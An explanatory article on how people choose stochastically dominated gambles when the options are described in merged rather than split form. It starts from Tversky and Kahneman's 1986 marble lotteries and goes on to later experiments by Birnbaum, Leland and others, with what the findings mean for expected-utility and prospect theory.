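# Transparent and nontransparent dominance in risky choice

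## What did Tversky and Kahneman find in 1986?

People choose the better of two gambles when it is plainly better. But many people, sometimes a majority, choose the worse one when the same two gambles are described in a way that makes it hard to see which is better.

Tversky and Kahneman (1986) described both parts of this finding in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. Amos Tversky, at Stanford University, and Daniel Kahneman, at the University of British Columbia, were psychologists, but they wrote the article in the *Journal of Business* for economists, who commonly assumed that the rules of rational choice also describe how people behave. Most of the article's examples came from their earlier work, but the marble lotteries, which show the effect most sharply, were new.

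### Expected utility, dominance and invariance

According to expected-utility theory, a person chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the person wants it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in any weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. This is a normative use of the theory, which concerns how people ought to choose. Economists have also used it descriptively, to explain how people do choose, and the 1986 experiments bear on that use.

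Tversky and Kahneman call dominance "perhaps the most obvious principle of rational choice". One option statewise dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. Suppose two bets on the same coin flip pay nothing on tails, but one pays $10 on heads and the other pays $12. The $12 bet statewise dominates the $10 bet. If the $12 bet instead pays only on tails, the $10 bet does better on heads, so neither statewise dominates. Anyone who cares only about money would still prefer the $12 bet, because both bets give an even chance of at least $10 and only the $12 bet gives any chance of $12. The $12 bet stochastically dominates the $10 bet, which means that for every amount it gives at least as high a chance of getting that amount or more, and for some amount a higher chance.

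A frame is a way of describing a set of options. "Ninety of 100 patients live" and "ten of 100 patients die" frame the same fact in two ways. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, had used "decision frame" to mean the chooser's conception of a problem, which depends partly on the wording and partly on the person's norms and habits. Invariance is the principle that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. It is so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it.

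People still violate invariance, because their preferences change when the same outcomes are described differently. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1982 study in which respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. For radiation, the figures are 100, 77 and 22. Of the 247 respondents who read these figures as survival rates, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read them as death rates. The effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for clinic patients.

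Still, nobody in that study gave a wrong answer. Radiation is safer at first and surgery is better after five years, so a sensible person could pick either, and only a comparison of the two groups reveals the inconsistency. Choosing a dominated gamble can't be defended in this way, because a person who wants more money rather than less has no reason to take one, whatever their taste for risk.

### The marble lotteries

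In Problem 7 of the 1986 article, 88 people chose between two lotteries. Each lottery is a box of marbles, and the colour of a randomly drawn marble determines what the player wins or loses.

| Problem 7 | 90% white | 6% red | 1% green | 1% blue | 2% yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $0 | win $45 | win $30 | lose $15 | lose $15 |
| Option B | $0 | win $45 | win $45 | lose $10 | lose $15 |

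Green pays $15 more in B, blue costs $5 less, and the other colours have the same outcomes in both lotteries. All 88 respondents chose B. Tversky and Kahneman found this unsurprising because the dominance is transparent, meaning that people can see it at once from the description, and they reject the dominated lottery without weighing it further.

A different group of 124 people answered Problem 8. It presents the same two lotteries in merged form, which combines equal outcomes within each lottery and adds their probabilities. Problem 7 uses the split form, which lists equal outcomes separately so that the two lotteries line up. Blue and yellow marbles both lose $15 in option A, so option C combines them into 3% yellow. Red and green both win $45 in option B, so option D combines them into 7% red, and the marble that loses $10 changes from blue to green.

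| Problem 8 | White | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option C | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 3%: lose $15 |
| Option D | 90%: $0 | 7%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |

This time 58% chose C, which is the inferior option A described differently. They did so even though Tversky and Kahneman had told them that one in ten participants, randomly selected, would play the chosen lottery for real. When asked for a cash equivalent, a majority also valued C above D.

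The dominance is now nontransparent, so people have to work it out by adding up, for each amount, the chance of getting at least that much.

| Chance of getting at least | $45 | $30 | $0 | −$10 | −$15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option C | 6% | 7% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Option D | 7% | 7% | 97% | 98% | 100% |

D's chance of yielding at least a given amount is never lower than C's, and it is higher for $45 and −$10. D differs from C only in that a 1% chance of winning $30 becomes a 1% chance of winning $45, and a 1% chance of losing $15 becomes a 1% chance of losing $10. If u stands for utility, the gain in expected utility from choosing D is 0.01 × [u(45) − u(30)] + 0.01 × [u(−10) − u(−15)]. Both brackets are positive for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever their attitude to risk. Expected-utility theory therefore rules out preferring C, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's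 *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) counts stochastic dominance among the theory's commitments. The average payoff is $2.55 for C and $2.75 for D.

D dominates C stochastically but not colour by colour. White, red and yellow marbles pay the same in both boxes, while a green marble wins $30 in C and loses $10 in D. Someone who compared the payoffs and ignored the percentages would conclude that C dominates D. A quick count of outcomes also favours C, which has two wins and one loss, while D has one win and two losses. Tversky and Kahneman point to both features, and add that the preference for C fits the decision weights of prospect theory, their own account of choice. They also propose that people commonly merge equal outcomes when they have spotted no dominated option. If so, the wording of Problem 8 only merges in advance what many respondents would have merged themselves.

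The 58% is weaker evidence than it looks. It represents 72 of 124 people, and if all 124 had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time. Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist who later ran many experiments on dominance, observes in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory in gambles* (2004) that the rate was not significantly above one half, so a sceptic could say the display merely confused some people into choosing at random.

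The strongest evidence is the contrast with Problem 7, where none of the 88 respondents chose the worse lottery. The two problems had different respondents, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a gap of 58 percentage points is far too wide to come from chance differences between the groups. Even on the sceptic's reading, a change of description took people from never choosing the worse lottery to choosing it about half the time, which shows that merging the outcomes hid the dominance. This doesn't establish that merging made the worse lottery positively attractive. The article's evidence for that stronger claim is the cash equivalents, for which Tversky and Kahneman give no percentage.

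The real-money incentive was also small. C is worth 20 cents less than D on average, and each respondent had a one-in-ten chance of playing, so choosing C meant giving up an expected two cents. Low stakes may well explain why few people did the sums, but they cannot explain why people chose differently in the two problems, because A and B also differ by 20 cents on average.

None of the 88 people erred when dominance was transparent, but this doesn't prove that nobody ever does. If the true error rate were 3%, a group of that size would still make no errors about one time in fifteen. In a report version of *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* dated May 1986, Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the dominance rule is "universally obeyed" when its application is transparent. The published article omits "universally", which fits the evidence better.

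### The paired decisions

Problem 2 in the 1986 article hides dominance in another way, by splitting each gamble across two decisions. Tversky and Kahneman had first published it in 1981, with 150 respondents. They asked people to look at both decisions before answering either. The letters here do not refer to the marble lotteries.

| Decision | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | A: a sure gain of $240 | 84% |
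| (i) | B: a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and a 75% chance to gain nothing | 16% |
| (ii) | C: a sure loss of $750 | 13% |
| (ii) | D: a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and a 25% chance to lose nothing | 87% |

Altogether 73% of respondents chose A and D, and 3% chose B and C. Adding the outcomes shows what they had picked:

- A and D: a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760.
- B and C: a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750.

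B and C together make the same gamble as A and D together, but with $10 added to every outcome. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose B and C. In 1986 they wrote that people "invariably" choose the dominant option when the gambles are combined this way.

The $10 difference comes from the first choice. B is worth $250 on average, so a person who takes the sure $240 gives up $10 to avoid a risk. C and D are both worth −$750 on average, so a person who then takes D accepts a risk of the same size for no gain on average. Each choice looks reasonable alone, since people are commonly cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid losses. Respondents were very surprised to learn that the two choices together left them $10 worse off than B and C would have.

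The percentages are consistent with people answering each question without regard to the other. If the two choices were unrelated, the share picking both A and D would be 84% of 87%, or 73%, which is what Tversky and Kahneman observed. Random choice, the sceptic's explanation for Problem 8, can't explain this result, because people choosing at random among the four possible pairs would pick A and D only a quarter of the time.

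The effect persisted with real money. Tversky and Kahneman gave another 126 respondents the same choices with the amounts divided by 50, so that the sure gain was $4.80 and the sure loss $15, and let one person in ten play the chosen gambles. They added a third decision with only positive outcomes so that the whole set would bring a positive return. In this group, 60% chose A and D, and 6% chose B and C.

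The error in Problem 2 differs somewhat from the error in Problem 8. The marble respondents saw the two rival lotteries together and misjudged which was better. Respondents to the paired decisions were never shown the rival combinations side by side, and they did not work them out for themselves. Because people failed to do this even though the sums were simple and the instructions encouraged them to consider both decisions, Tversky and Kahneman doubted that anyone would do it unaided in something as complicated as choosing a portfolio of investments.

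### The comparison with a visual illusion

Tversky and Kahneman used the Müller-Lyer illusion to explain what transparency does. A line with fins that open outwards at each end, like the tail of an arrow, looks longer than a line with arrowheads at its ends. The two lines are usually equal, but Tversky and Kahneman made the line that looks longer the shorter one. They then drew the same lines inside a rectangle. The viewer can see against its edges that the lower line extends further than the upper one, and can infer which is longer instead of relying on how long each looks.

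Problem 8 corresponds to the bare figure. Respondents form an impression of how attractive each lottery is, and many find C more attractive. The extra colours in Problem 7 correspond to the rectangle, because they let a person conclude that one lottery is better without first judging what either is worth. Some people can detect dominance without this help. Tversky and Kahneman think that detecting it depends on sophistication and experience as well as on the frame, so an expert might immediately see what most of their respondents missed.

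The comparison with the Müller-Lyer figure is inexact in one respect. The figure's lines still look wrong after one has measured them, and some framing effects persist in the same way. In a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 lives, 72% of respondents preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same programmes were described by the number of deaths, 78% of another group preferred the gamble. Many people who saw both versions still wanted to keep both answers, even though they also wanted to be consistent. The paired decisions do not create this conflict, and Tversky and Kahneman placed them among the cases where the advantage of one frame becomes evident as soon as people compare the two.

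## What hides dominance, and how often do people then choose the worse gamble?

Tversky and Kahneman showed that one description of the marble lotteries makes dominance transparent and another hides it, but they gave no rule for predicting whether a given description will reveal or hide dominance. Robin Hogarth and Melvin Reder, who edited the 1986 journal issue that carried the article, complained about this at the time. Without such a rule, the explanation risks being circular, since a problem could be called transparent because people get it right, and people could then be said to get it right because it is transparent.

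### A definition of a transparent frame

Leland, Schneider and Wilcox, in *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty*, cite this complaint and answer it with a definition. They consider tables that give each lottery a row and put one outcome and its probability in each cell. Such a table is a transparent frame if it has five properties:

- **Common consequence separation:** whatever the lotteries share, meaning the same outcome with the same probability, stands apart from the rest.
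- **Monotonicity:** the remaining outcomes run from best to worst, so that the best in one row lines up with the best in the other.
- **Alignment:** the two probabilities in each column are equal.
- **Completeness:** the probabilities in each row add up to 100%.
- **Relevance:** no column has a probability of zero.

For example, Options C and D from Problem 8 both give a 90% chance of $0, at least a 6% chance of winning $45 and at least a 2% chance of losing $15. The remaining 2% of each lottery goes in the first two columns.

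| | 1% | 1% | 6% | 90% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option C | win $30 | lose $15 | win $45 | $0 | lose $15 |
| Option D | win $45 | lose $10 | win $45 | $0 | lose $15 |

These columns are the same as those in Problem 7, except for their order, and nobody chose the worse lottery in that problem. Leland and colleagues prove that every pair of lotteries has exactly one transparent frame, if we ignore which lottery goes on top. A researcher can therefore construct that frame before knowing how anyone will choose, which avoids the circularity.

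They also prove that a stochastically dominant lottery is at least as good as its rival in every column of this frame. The reader can therefore see the dominance by comparing the two lotteries column by column, without adding anything up.

The merged form, which they call a minimal frame, uses as few columns as possible. In Problem 8, it pairs a 1% chance of winning $30 with a 1% chance of losing $10, and they think this comparison determines which gamble people choose.

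### The experiment with 137 students

Leland and colleagues tested their definition in 2016 on 137 undergraduates at a US university. Each student chose one lottery from each of 100 pairs, then played one of those choices, selected at random, for money. Three of the choices involved a dominated lottery, and every student saw each of these in both layouts.

| Share choosing the worse lottery | Transparent frame | Merged form |
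|---|---|---|
| First choice | 3% | 67% |
| Second choice | 2% | 81% |
| Third choice | 3% | 57% |

Unlike the respondents to the marble problems, many of these students contradicted themselves. On each of the three choices, at least 54% must have picked the better lottery in the transparent frame and the worse one in merged form. Guessing can't explain the results either, since it would produce rates near 50%, well below 67% and 81% of 137 people.

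The transparent frames also changed choices in which neither lottery dominated and a sensible person could choose either. Across twelve comparisons, students chose the riskier lottery 30.9 percentage points less often, on average, in the transparent frames than in merged form. In a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40, for example, the two probabilities look similar in merged form, which favours the larger prize. The transparent frame has a separate 5% column in which the safer lottery pays $30 and the riskier one pays nothing, which makes the safer lottery look better.

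Some of the choices tested for the Allais pattern. People who show this pattern prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice only removes a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options in the first. The students showed the pattern in merged form in all four groups of problems. In transparent frames, it reversed in three of the four groups, which no theory known to Leland and colleagues predicts. If transparent frames only removed errors, the pattern should have disappeared, so they also influence people's preferences. This matters less when one lottery dominates the other, because the dominant lottery is better regardless of the frame.

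### Birnbaum's recipe

A transparent frame differs from a merged one in several ways, so we can't tell from the students' choices which difference matters. Birnbaum had already separated some of these differences, using pairs of gambles he designed to make people choose the worse one. He started from a root gamble with a 10% chance of £12 and a 90% chance of £96.

1. Split the 10% chance of £12 into two chances of 5%, and raise one of the prizes to £14. The result, G+, is slightly better than the root gamble.
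2. Go back to the root gamble, split the 90% chance of £96 into 85% and 5%, and lower the prize on the 5% branch to £90. The result, G−, is slightly worse than the root gamble.

| Gamble | Low prize | Middle prize | High prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G+ | 5%: £12 | 5%: £14 | 90%: £96 | £87.70 |
| G− | 10%: £12 | 5%: £90 | 85%: £96 | £87.30 |

G+ dominates the root gamble, which dominates G−, so G+ dominates G−. But G+ now has two poor prizes and one good one, while G− has two good prizes and one poor one. Someone who treats the two gambles' lowest prizes as roughly equal, and their highest prizes as roughly equal, is left comparing the middle prizes, £14 and £90.

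Further splitting undoes the effect. Each gamble below is the same as before, but the branches now line up.

| Gamble | 5% | 5% | 5% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G+ | £12 | £14 | £96 | £96 |
| G− | £12 | £12 | £90 | £96 |

In 1997, Birnbaum published the prediction that people would choose G−, which no one had yet tested. He and Juan Navarrete then ran the experiment with 100 undergraduates, and about 70% chose the dominated gamble in this choice and three others like it. This was significantly more than half, whereas the rate in Problem 8 was not.

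### Probability formats, colours and splitting

The format used to present probabilities made little difference compared with whether the gambles were in merged or split form. Birnbaum tested whether people would see the dominance if the probabilities were easier to grasp, in four studies with 3,440 participants, using dollar amounts. Some participants read decimal probabilities, and others saw pie charts, numbers of tickets or marbles, or a list of all the tickets in each gamble. Averaged over the twelve new conditions, participants chose the worse gamble 64.3% of the time in merged form and 12.2% of the time in split form.

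The ticket lists showed the prize on each of a gamble's 20 tickets, so participants could cross off equal tickets and compare the rest without arithmetic. When all tickets with the same prize shared a line, about 60% of participants still chose the worse gamble. Splitting these lines so that the two gambles' groups of tickets matched cut that share to 9% in one choice and 16% in another.

Adding up the probabilities for people did not help either. In one condition, Birnbaum gave the chances of winning each amount or more, which are the figures that establish stochastic dominance. G+ had a 90% chance of at least $96 and a 95% chance of at least $14, while G− had an 85% chance of at least $96 and a 90% chance of at least $90. Participants chose the worse gamble 83% of the time, compared with 62% for an ordinary text version. Unwillingness to add therefore does not fully explain why people choose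 the worse gamble in the merged form.

Colour was the other possible reason people missed the dominance, because the green marble in Problem 8 pays more in the inferior lottery. But Problems 7 and 8 differ in splitting as well as in what the colours pay, so Tversky and Kahneman's experiment could not separate their effects. Birnbaum varied the two independently in a study of 157 undergraduates, giving corresponding branches either the same colour in both gambles or different colours.

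| Share of choices for the worse gamble | Merged form | Split form |
|---|---|---|
| Same colours | 74.6% | 14.6% |
| Different colours | 74.1% | 16.6% |

Splitting changed the rate of choosing the dominated gamble by about 60 percentage points, while colour changed it by at most two. These gambles had no losing outcomes, so the study leaves open whether the number of wins and losses also influenced choices in Problem 8. It does show that most people will choose a dominated gamble even without matching colours.

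### Teaching people to split the gambles

If merging hides dominance, people might avoid the worse gamble by learning to split the gambles themselves. Education appears to help somewhat. In Birnbaum's earlier surveys, about 70% of high-school graduates chose the worse gamble, compared with 60% of people with bachelor's degrees, 50% of people with PhDs, and 42% of PhDs who had read an article or book on decision making. Birnbaum suspected that effective training might take a graduate course, while some of his collaborators expected a short lesson to be enough. *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum, 2025) describes two experiments that grew out of this disagreement.

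Of the 1,309 people recruited online for the first experiment, 1,072 were included in the analysis. Among people who saw G+ and G− in merged form, 68% chose G−, compared with 18% of those who saw the split form. The people in the merged groups then watched an animation that switched between the two forms. They had to switch at least six times, and were told to compare the gambles ticket by ticket, before choosing again in merged form.

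The training reduced choices of the worse gamble by only 11 percentage points. About 24% of participants switched from the worse gamble to the better one, but 13% switched the other way. Results were similar whether people had trained on the same pair they later chose from or on a different pair.

The stakes were tiny, since only one participant won the prize. Carelessness may explain some of the 18% error rate in split form, which is well above the 2% to 3% among Leland's paid students. But it can't explain the 50-point gap between the forms, because the incentive was the same in both.

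For the second experiment, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues recruited 1,998 people and tested five possible explanations for the persistent errors and the small effect of training.

Repeating the choice without training made little difference. A control group waited 20 seconds instead of training, and its rate of choosing G− went from 65.4% to 66.2%. In the matching trained group, the rate fell from 69.7% to 59.2%, so the training had a small effect.

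People may knowingly violate dominance, preferring G− even though they realise that G+ is more likely to pay better. If each gamble has its own draw, G+ beats G− 14% of the time, G− beats G+ 9% of the time, and otherwise they tie. One group of 395 people chose between the gambles and also judged which was more likely to yield a better outcome. Before training, about 305 of them chose G−, and at least 282 of those also said that G− was more likely to pay better. This suggests that they misjudged the gambles rather than knowingly choosing the worse one. However, nearly half the group got the same question wrong about a practice pair in which the gamble with the lower average payoff was more likely to pay better, so some people may have thought the question was about which gamble was better overall.

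**Indifference.** Having to choose between gambles they see as equal does not seem to be why most people pick G−. When another 401 people could answer that they were indifferent, 73.6% still chose G− before training. Only 17 said they were indifferent before training, and 6 afterwards. Two-thirds of the group also did not say they were indifferent between the merged and split forms of G+, which are the same gamble.

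People may stick to their first answer to appear consistent. A group that trained before making any choice had a violation rate 3.7 points lower, but the difference could be due to chance.

Random errors, such as slips of attention, could inflate or conceal the effect. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues gave people the same choice more than once to estimate how often they slipped and how many truly preferred the worse gamble (G−) to the better one (G+). They estimated that 63% of trained participants did, compared with 72% of the control group. For a similar pair of gambles, the figures were 59% and 74%.

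The last result is the best evidence against the idea that a confusing display made people choose at random. Most people in these experiments consistently prefer the worse gamble when the gambles are in merged form, and most of them still prefer it after being shown that the two forms are equivalent.

### Could regret justify the choice?

Wanting to avoid regret could still be a reason to choose option C in Problem 8, even though D gives better chances overall. If a single draw settled both lotteries, someone who chose D and drew a green marble would lose $10, knowing that C would have paid $30.

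The boxes in Problem 8 contain different numbers of red and yellow marbles, so one draw could not have settled both lotteries, though respondents might have imagined that it did. Leland and colleagues instead used a bag of red tickets for one lottery and a separate bag of blue tickets for the other, so a ticket from one bag gave no information about what the other would have paid. Regret theory, developed by the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, implies that people will not choose a dominated lottery under these conditions. Leland and colleagues' students did so in 57% to 81% of merged choices. Some may have compared the columns as though a single ticket decided both lotteries, but that would be a misreading, not a reason to prefer the worse lottery.

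### How common are these choices?

These rates come from gambles that researchers designed to mislead, so they are a poor guide to how often people choose dominated gambles in general. Birnbaum illustrated this by simulating random pairs of three-branch gambles. One gamble dominated the other in a third of the pairs. His model of choice, which correctly predicts that most people prefer G− to G+, predicted a preference for the dominated gamble in fewer than two of every 10,000 pairs. The simulation did not measure people's actual choices.

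Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, analysed actual choices from a much larger and more varied set of lottery problems. One lottery dominated the other in 1,780 of the problems, and neither dominated in 9,140. They paired every problem of the first kind with every problem of the second, making about 16.3 million comparisons. They counted a "directional dominance violation" whenever the dominant lottery's share of choices was lower than the share of the more popular lottery in the other problem. Violations occurred in 7.66% of comparisons, but this is not how often people chose the dominated lottery. For example, if 85% of people chose the dominant lottery in one problem and 90% chose the more popular lottery in the other, the pair counts as a violation, even though only 15% chose the dominated lottery.

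The figure still limits the number of problems in which a majority could have chosen the dominated lottery. The more popular of two lotteries always has at least half the choices. If a majority chose the dominated lottery in some problem, the dominant one had less than half, and all 9,140 of that problem's comparisons would count as violations. Since only 7.66% of all comparisons were violations, this can have happened in at most 136 of the 1,780 problems. With Birnbaum's recipe, by contrast, a majority usually chooses the worse gamble.

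## Does the finding refute expected-utility theory as a description of choice?

The finding refutes expected-utility theory as a description of choice if the theory is supposed to predict what people choose regardless of how the options are described. The marble lotteries show that it can't, since many people chose the worse lottery once its outcomes were merged. Tversky and Kahneman went further and concluded that no revision of the theory can make it both a sound guide to choosing and an accurate account of how people choose.

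### The argument from four principles

They trace expected-utility theory to four main principles: cancellation, transitivity, dominance and invariance.

Cancellation is the principle that a state of the world should not affect a choice if it gives the same outcome whichever option is chosen. Someone who prefers a bicycle to a guitar should also prefer a ticket that wins a bicycle if it rains tomorrow to one that wins a guitar if it rains, because both tickets win nothing if it stays dry. The argument for cancellation is that only one state will occur, so it makes sense to compare the options state by state. Economists usually discuss it as the "independence axiom".

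Transitivity means that someone who prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, also prefers X to Z. It holds whenever each option has a value independent of the alternatives. It can fail when people care about regret, because their regret depends on what they turned down. The usual argument for transitivity is that someone with circular preferences would pay for a series of exchanges and end up with what they started with.

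Several theorists had already weakened cancellation because many people violate it in examples devised by Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg. Others, including Loomes and Sugden with regret theory, had given up transitivity. Both groups relaxed the normative theory so that it could still describe how people choose, and almost all of the new theories kept dominance and invariance.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that, because of dominance and invariance, no single theory can both describe how people choose and tell them how they should. A theory that lets people choose a plainly worse gamble, or change their minds because of the wording, can't tell them how they should choose, but a theory that forbids these things is false of many people.

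### Cancellation also depends on the description

Problems 9 to 11 suggest that theorists gave up cancellation too quickly. About 80 people answered each problem, and one in ten had the chance to play for real money.

| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | $30 for certain (78% chose it) | 80% chance of $45 (22%) |
| 10 | 25% chance of $30 (42%) | 20% chance of $45 (58%) |
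| 11 | 25% chance of reaching a second stage, which pays $30 for certain (74%) | 25% chance of reaching a second stage, which gives an 80% chance of $45 (26%) |

If the utility of nothing is zero, preferring the certain $30 in Problem 9 means u(30) > 0.8 × u(45). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(45), so the same person should choose the 25% chance of $30 in Problem 10. Most people chose the 20% chance of $45. Cutting a chance from 100% to 25% matters more to people than cutting it from 80% to 20%, which Tversky and Kahneman call the certainty effect.

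A theory with a weaker form of cancellation can allow the switch between Problems 9 and 10. It can't explain the switch back in Problem 11, which offers the same chances of the same prizes as Problem 10. People had to choose before they knew whether they would reach the second stage, so the $30 was no more certain than in Problem 10. But because the two-stage description separated out the 75% chance of getting nothing, people ignored that chance, as cancellation requires, and chose as they had in Problem 9.

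The effects were equally strong in a version that equalised the opportunities for regret, so they probably do not depend on the regret of gambling in the second stage, losing, and knowing that one could have had $30. Seventy-two physicians showed the same pattern when choosing between cancer treatments. When offered a certain 18 years of life or an 80% chance of 30 years, 65% preferred the 18 years. When the chances were cut to 25% and 20%, 68% chose the treatment offering 30 years. When the same chances were described in two stages, with a 25% chance that the tumour was treatable, 68% chose the 18 years, which were certain only if the tumour was treatable.

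The parallel with dominance is imperfect because setting the shared outcome apart doesn't always lead people to the choices that cancellation requires. Leland and colleagues, for example, found a reversed Allais pattern in their transparent frames.

### How prospect theory explains Problem 8

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, is purely descriptive. In it, people choose in two phases. They first frame the options and reject any they recognize as dominated. If they notice no dominance, they evaluate each gamble and choose the one with the higher value.

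A gamble's value is the sum, over its branches, of w(p) × v(x). Here v(x) is the value of a gain or loss of x, and w(p) is the decision weight, which replaces the probability p. The 1986 article states this rule only for gambles with two non-zero outcomes, so applying it to the marble lotteries means adding a term for each extra branch. It also gives no numerical weights. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, later estimated some from the choices of 25 graduate students. Their median estimates give these formulas:

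- For a gain, v(x) = x^0.88. For a loss, v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88, so losses count more than equal gains.
- w(p) = p^c / [p^c + (1 − p)^c]^(1/c), where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

With these weights, small probabilities count for more when they are split. A 1% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.055 and a 6% chance has a weight of 0.144, for a total of 0.200, while a single 7% chance has a weight of 0.156. The table shows how much each outcome adds to a lottery's value.

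| Lottery | Winning $45 | Winning $30 | Losing $10 | Losing $15 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (split) | 4.12 | 1.10 | – | −2.49 | 2.73 |
| B (split) | 5.69 | – | −0.68 | −1.52 | 3.49 |
| C (A merged) | 4.12 | 1.10 | – | −1.97 | 3.25 |
| D (B merged) | 4.45 | – | −0.68 | −1.52 | 2.25 |

Merging the two chances of winning $45 in B, the better lottery, lowers its value by 1.24, while merging the two chances of losing $15 in A raises its value by 0.52. As a result, B is worth more than A, but D, the merged form of B, is worth less than C, the merged form of A.

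This shows that the theory can produce the reversal with reasonable numbers, though it isn't a precise test. Tversky and Kahneman found that their weighting formula fitted well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but the result here depends on probabilities of 1% to 3%.

### Machina's objection and the new rule

Some economists thought such an explanation should count against a theory. Mark Machina, of the University of California, San Diego, had developed an alternative in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (1982) that drops cancellation but can keep both transitivity and dominance. His *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations* (1985) argues that prospect theory necessarily implies a preference for some dominated gambles, and that this makes such models "unacceptable as descriptive theories".

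Tversky and Kahneman replied that people do choose dominated gambles, in Problems 2 and 8, as prospect theory predicts. The reply is sound on this point, since a prediction of irrational choices can still be true. But the theory's weights also imply stranger choices. A gamble with ten separate 1% chances of winning slightly different amounts, all just under $45, has a combined weight of 0.55, compared with 0.19 for a single 10% chance of $45, so the theory gives the worse gamble almost three times the value. The theory can avoid this prediction only through its rule that people reject options they see are dominated, and it doesn't specify when people will see the dominance.

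In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman changed the rule themselves. They said the old weights could violate stochastic dominance, which many theorists were reluctant to give up, and were hard to extend to gambles with many outcomes. The new version, cumulative prospect theory, uses a method that the economist John Quiggin had introduced. It applies the weighting formula to the probability of winning, or of losing, at least a given amount, instead of to the probability of each branch.

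In option C, for example, the chance of winning at least $45 is 6% and the chance of winning at least $30 is 7%. The $30 prize gets only the difference between the weights of these two chances, 0.156 − 0.144 = 0.012, whereas the old rule gave it 0.055. Splitting a branch no longer changes an option's value, because it doesn't change these cumulative chances. A and C are now both worth 2.38, and B and D are both worth 2.61.

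The better lottery is therefore valued more highly in either form, so the earlier explanation of Problem 8 no longer works. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged this. They kept a framing phase, so a defender could still attribute the wrong choices to how people represent the lotteries before valuing them. But as they also noted, no formal theory of framing existed to predict when that would happen.

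### A model in which splitting matters

In *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998) showed that a theory can allow a true preference for G− over G+ only if it gives up at least one of three assumptions: raising a prize always improves a gamble, merging equal outcomes never changes its value, and preferences are transitive. If all three hold, the splits in Birnbaum's recipe change nothing, so the raised prize makes G+ better than the root gamble and the lowered prize makes G− worse. By transitivity, G+ is then better than G−.

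Birnbaum's transfer-of-attention-exchange model, or TAX, drops the assumption about merging. Each branch starts with a weight equal to its probability raised to the power 0.7. In a gamble with three branches, a quarter of each branch's starting weight then moves to each branch with a lower prize, as though the person's attention shifted to the worse outcomes. The gamble's value is the weighted average of its prizes, using the final weights.

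In G+, the 90% chance of £96 gets only 40% of the weight, and the two poor prizes share the rest. In G−, the two good prizes together get 63%. TAX therefore values G+ at about £45.80 and G− at about £63.10. In split form, each gamble has four branches, and each branch passes on a fifth of its weight instead of a quarter. G+ is then worth about £53.10 and G− about £51.40, so the model also predicts that most people will choose correctly.

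TAX satisfies transitivity and implies that raising a prize always makes a gamble better. But it doesn't preserve every obvious form of dominance. In an *Erratum*, Birnbaum withdrew an earlier statement that moving probability from a worse prize to a better one always improves a gamble under TAX.

The model does more than describe known results, because Birnbaum derived his 1997 prediction from an earlier model of the same family, whose parameters were already published. *A Comparison of Five Models that Predict Violations of First-Order Stochastic Dominance* (Birnbaum, 2005) later reported seven studies with 1,802 participants. How often people chose the dominated gamble varied systematically with the probabilities, which ruled out a rival account based on a simple heuristic.

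### Which theories fail along with expected utility?

The contrast between merged and split gambles counts against any theory in which choice depends only on the probability of each outcome. Such theories include expected-utility theory, Machina's alternative, and cumulative prospect theory without an added account of framing. The finding therefore gives no reason to replace expected utility with another theory that treats merged and split gambles alike.

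*Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with a different kind of experiment. Each subject divided 50 budgets among three securities at varying prices. Each security paid out in one of three equally likely states. Buying more of one security than of a cheaper one violates stochastic dominance in this setting, because swapping the two quantities would give the same chances of the same payouts for less money.

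Dembo and colleagues measured how far they had to shrink the budgets before a subject's choices fitted a given theory. If errors of up to about 5% of the budget are allowed, 63% of subjects chose as though they were maximising some stable utility function. Only 28% fitted one that also respected stochastic dominance, and 16% fitted expected utility. For 85% of subjects, the departure from consistent, dominance-respecting choice was larger than the additional departure from expected utility. Theories that relax only cancellation therefore address the smaller departure for most people. The departures may include ordinary carelessness, but they occurred even though nobody had designed the budgets to hide dominance.

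### Could the choices be mistakes about the options?

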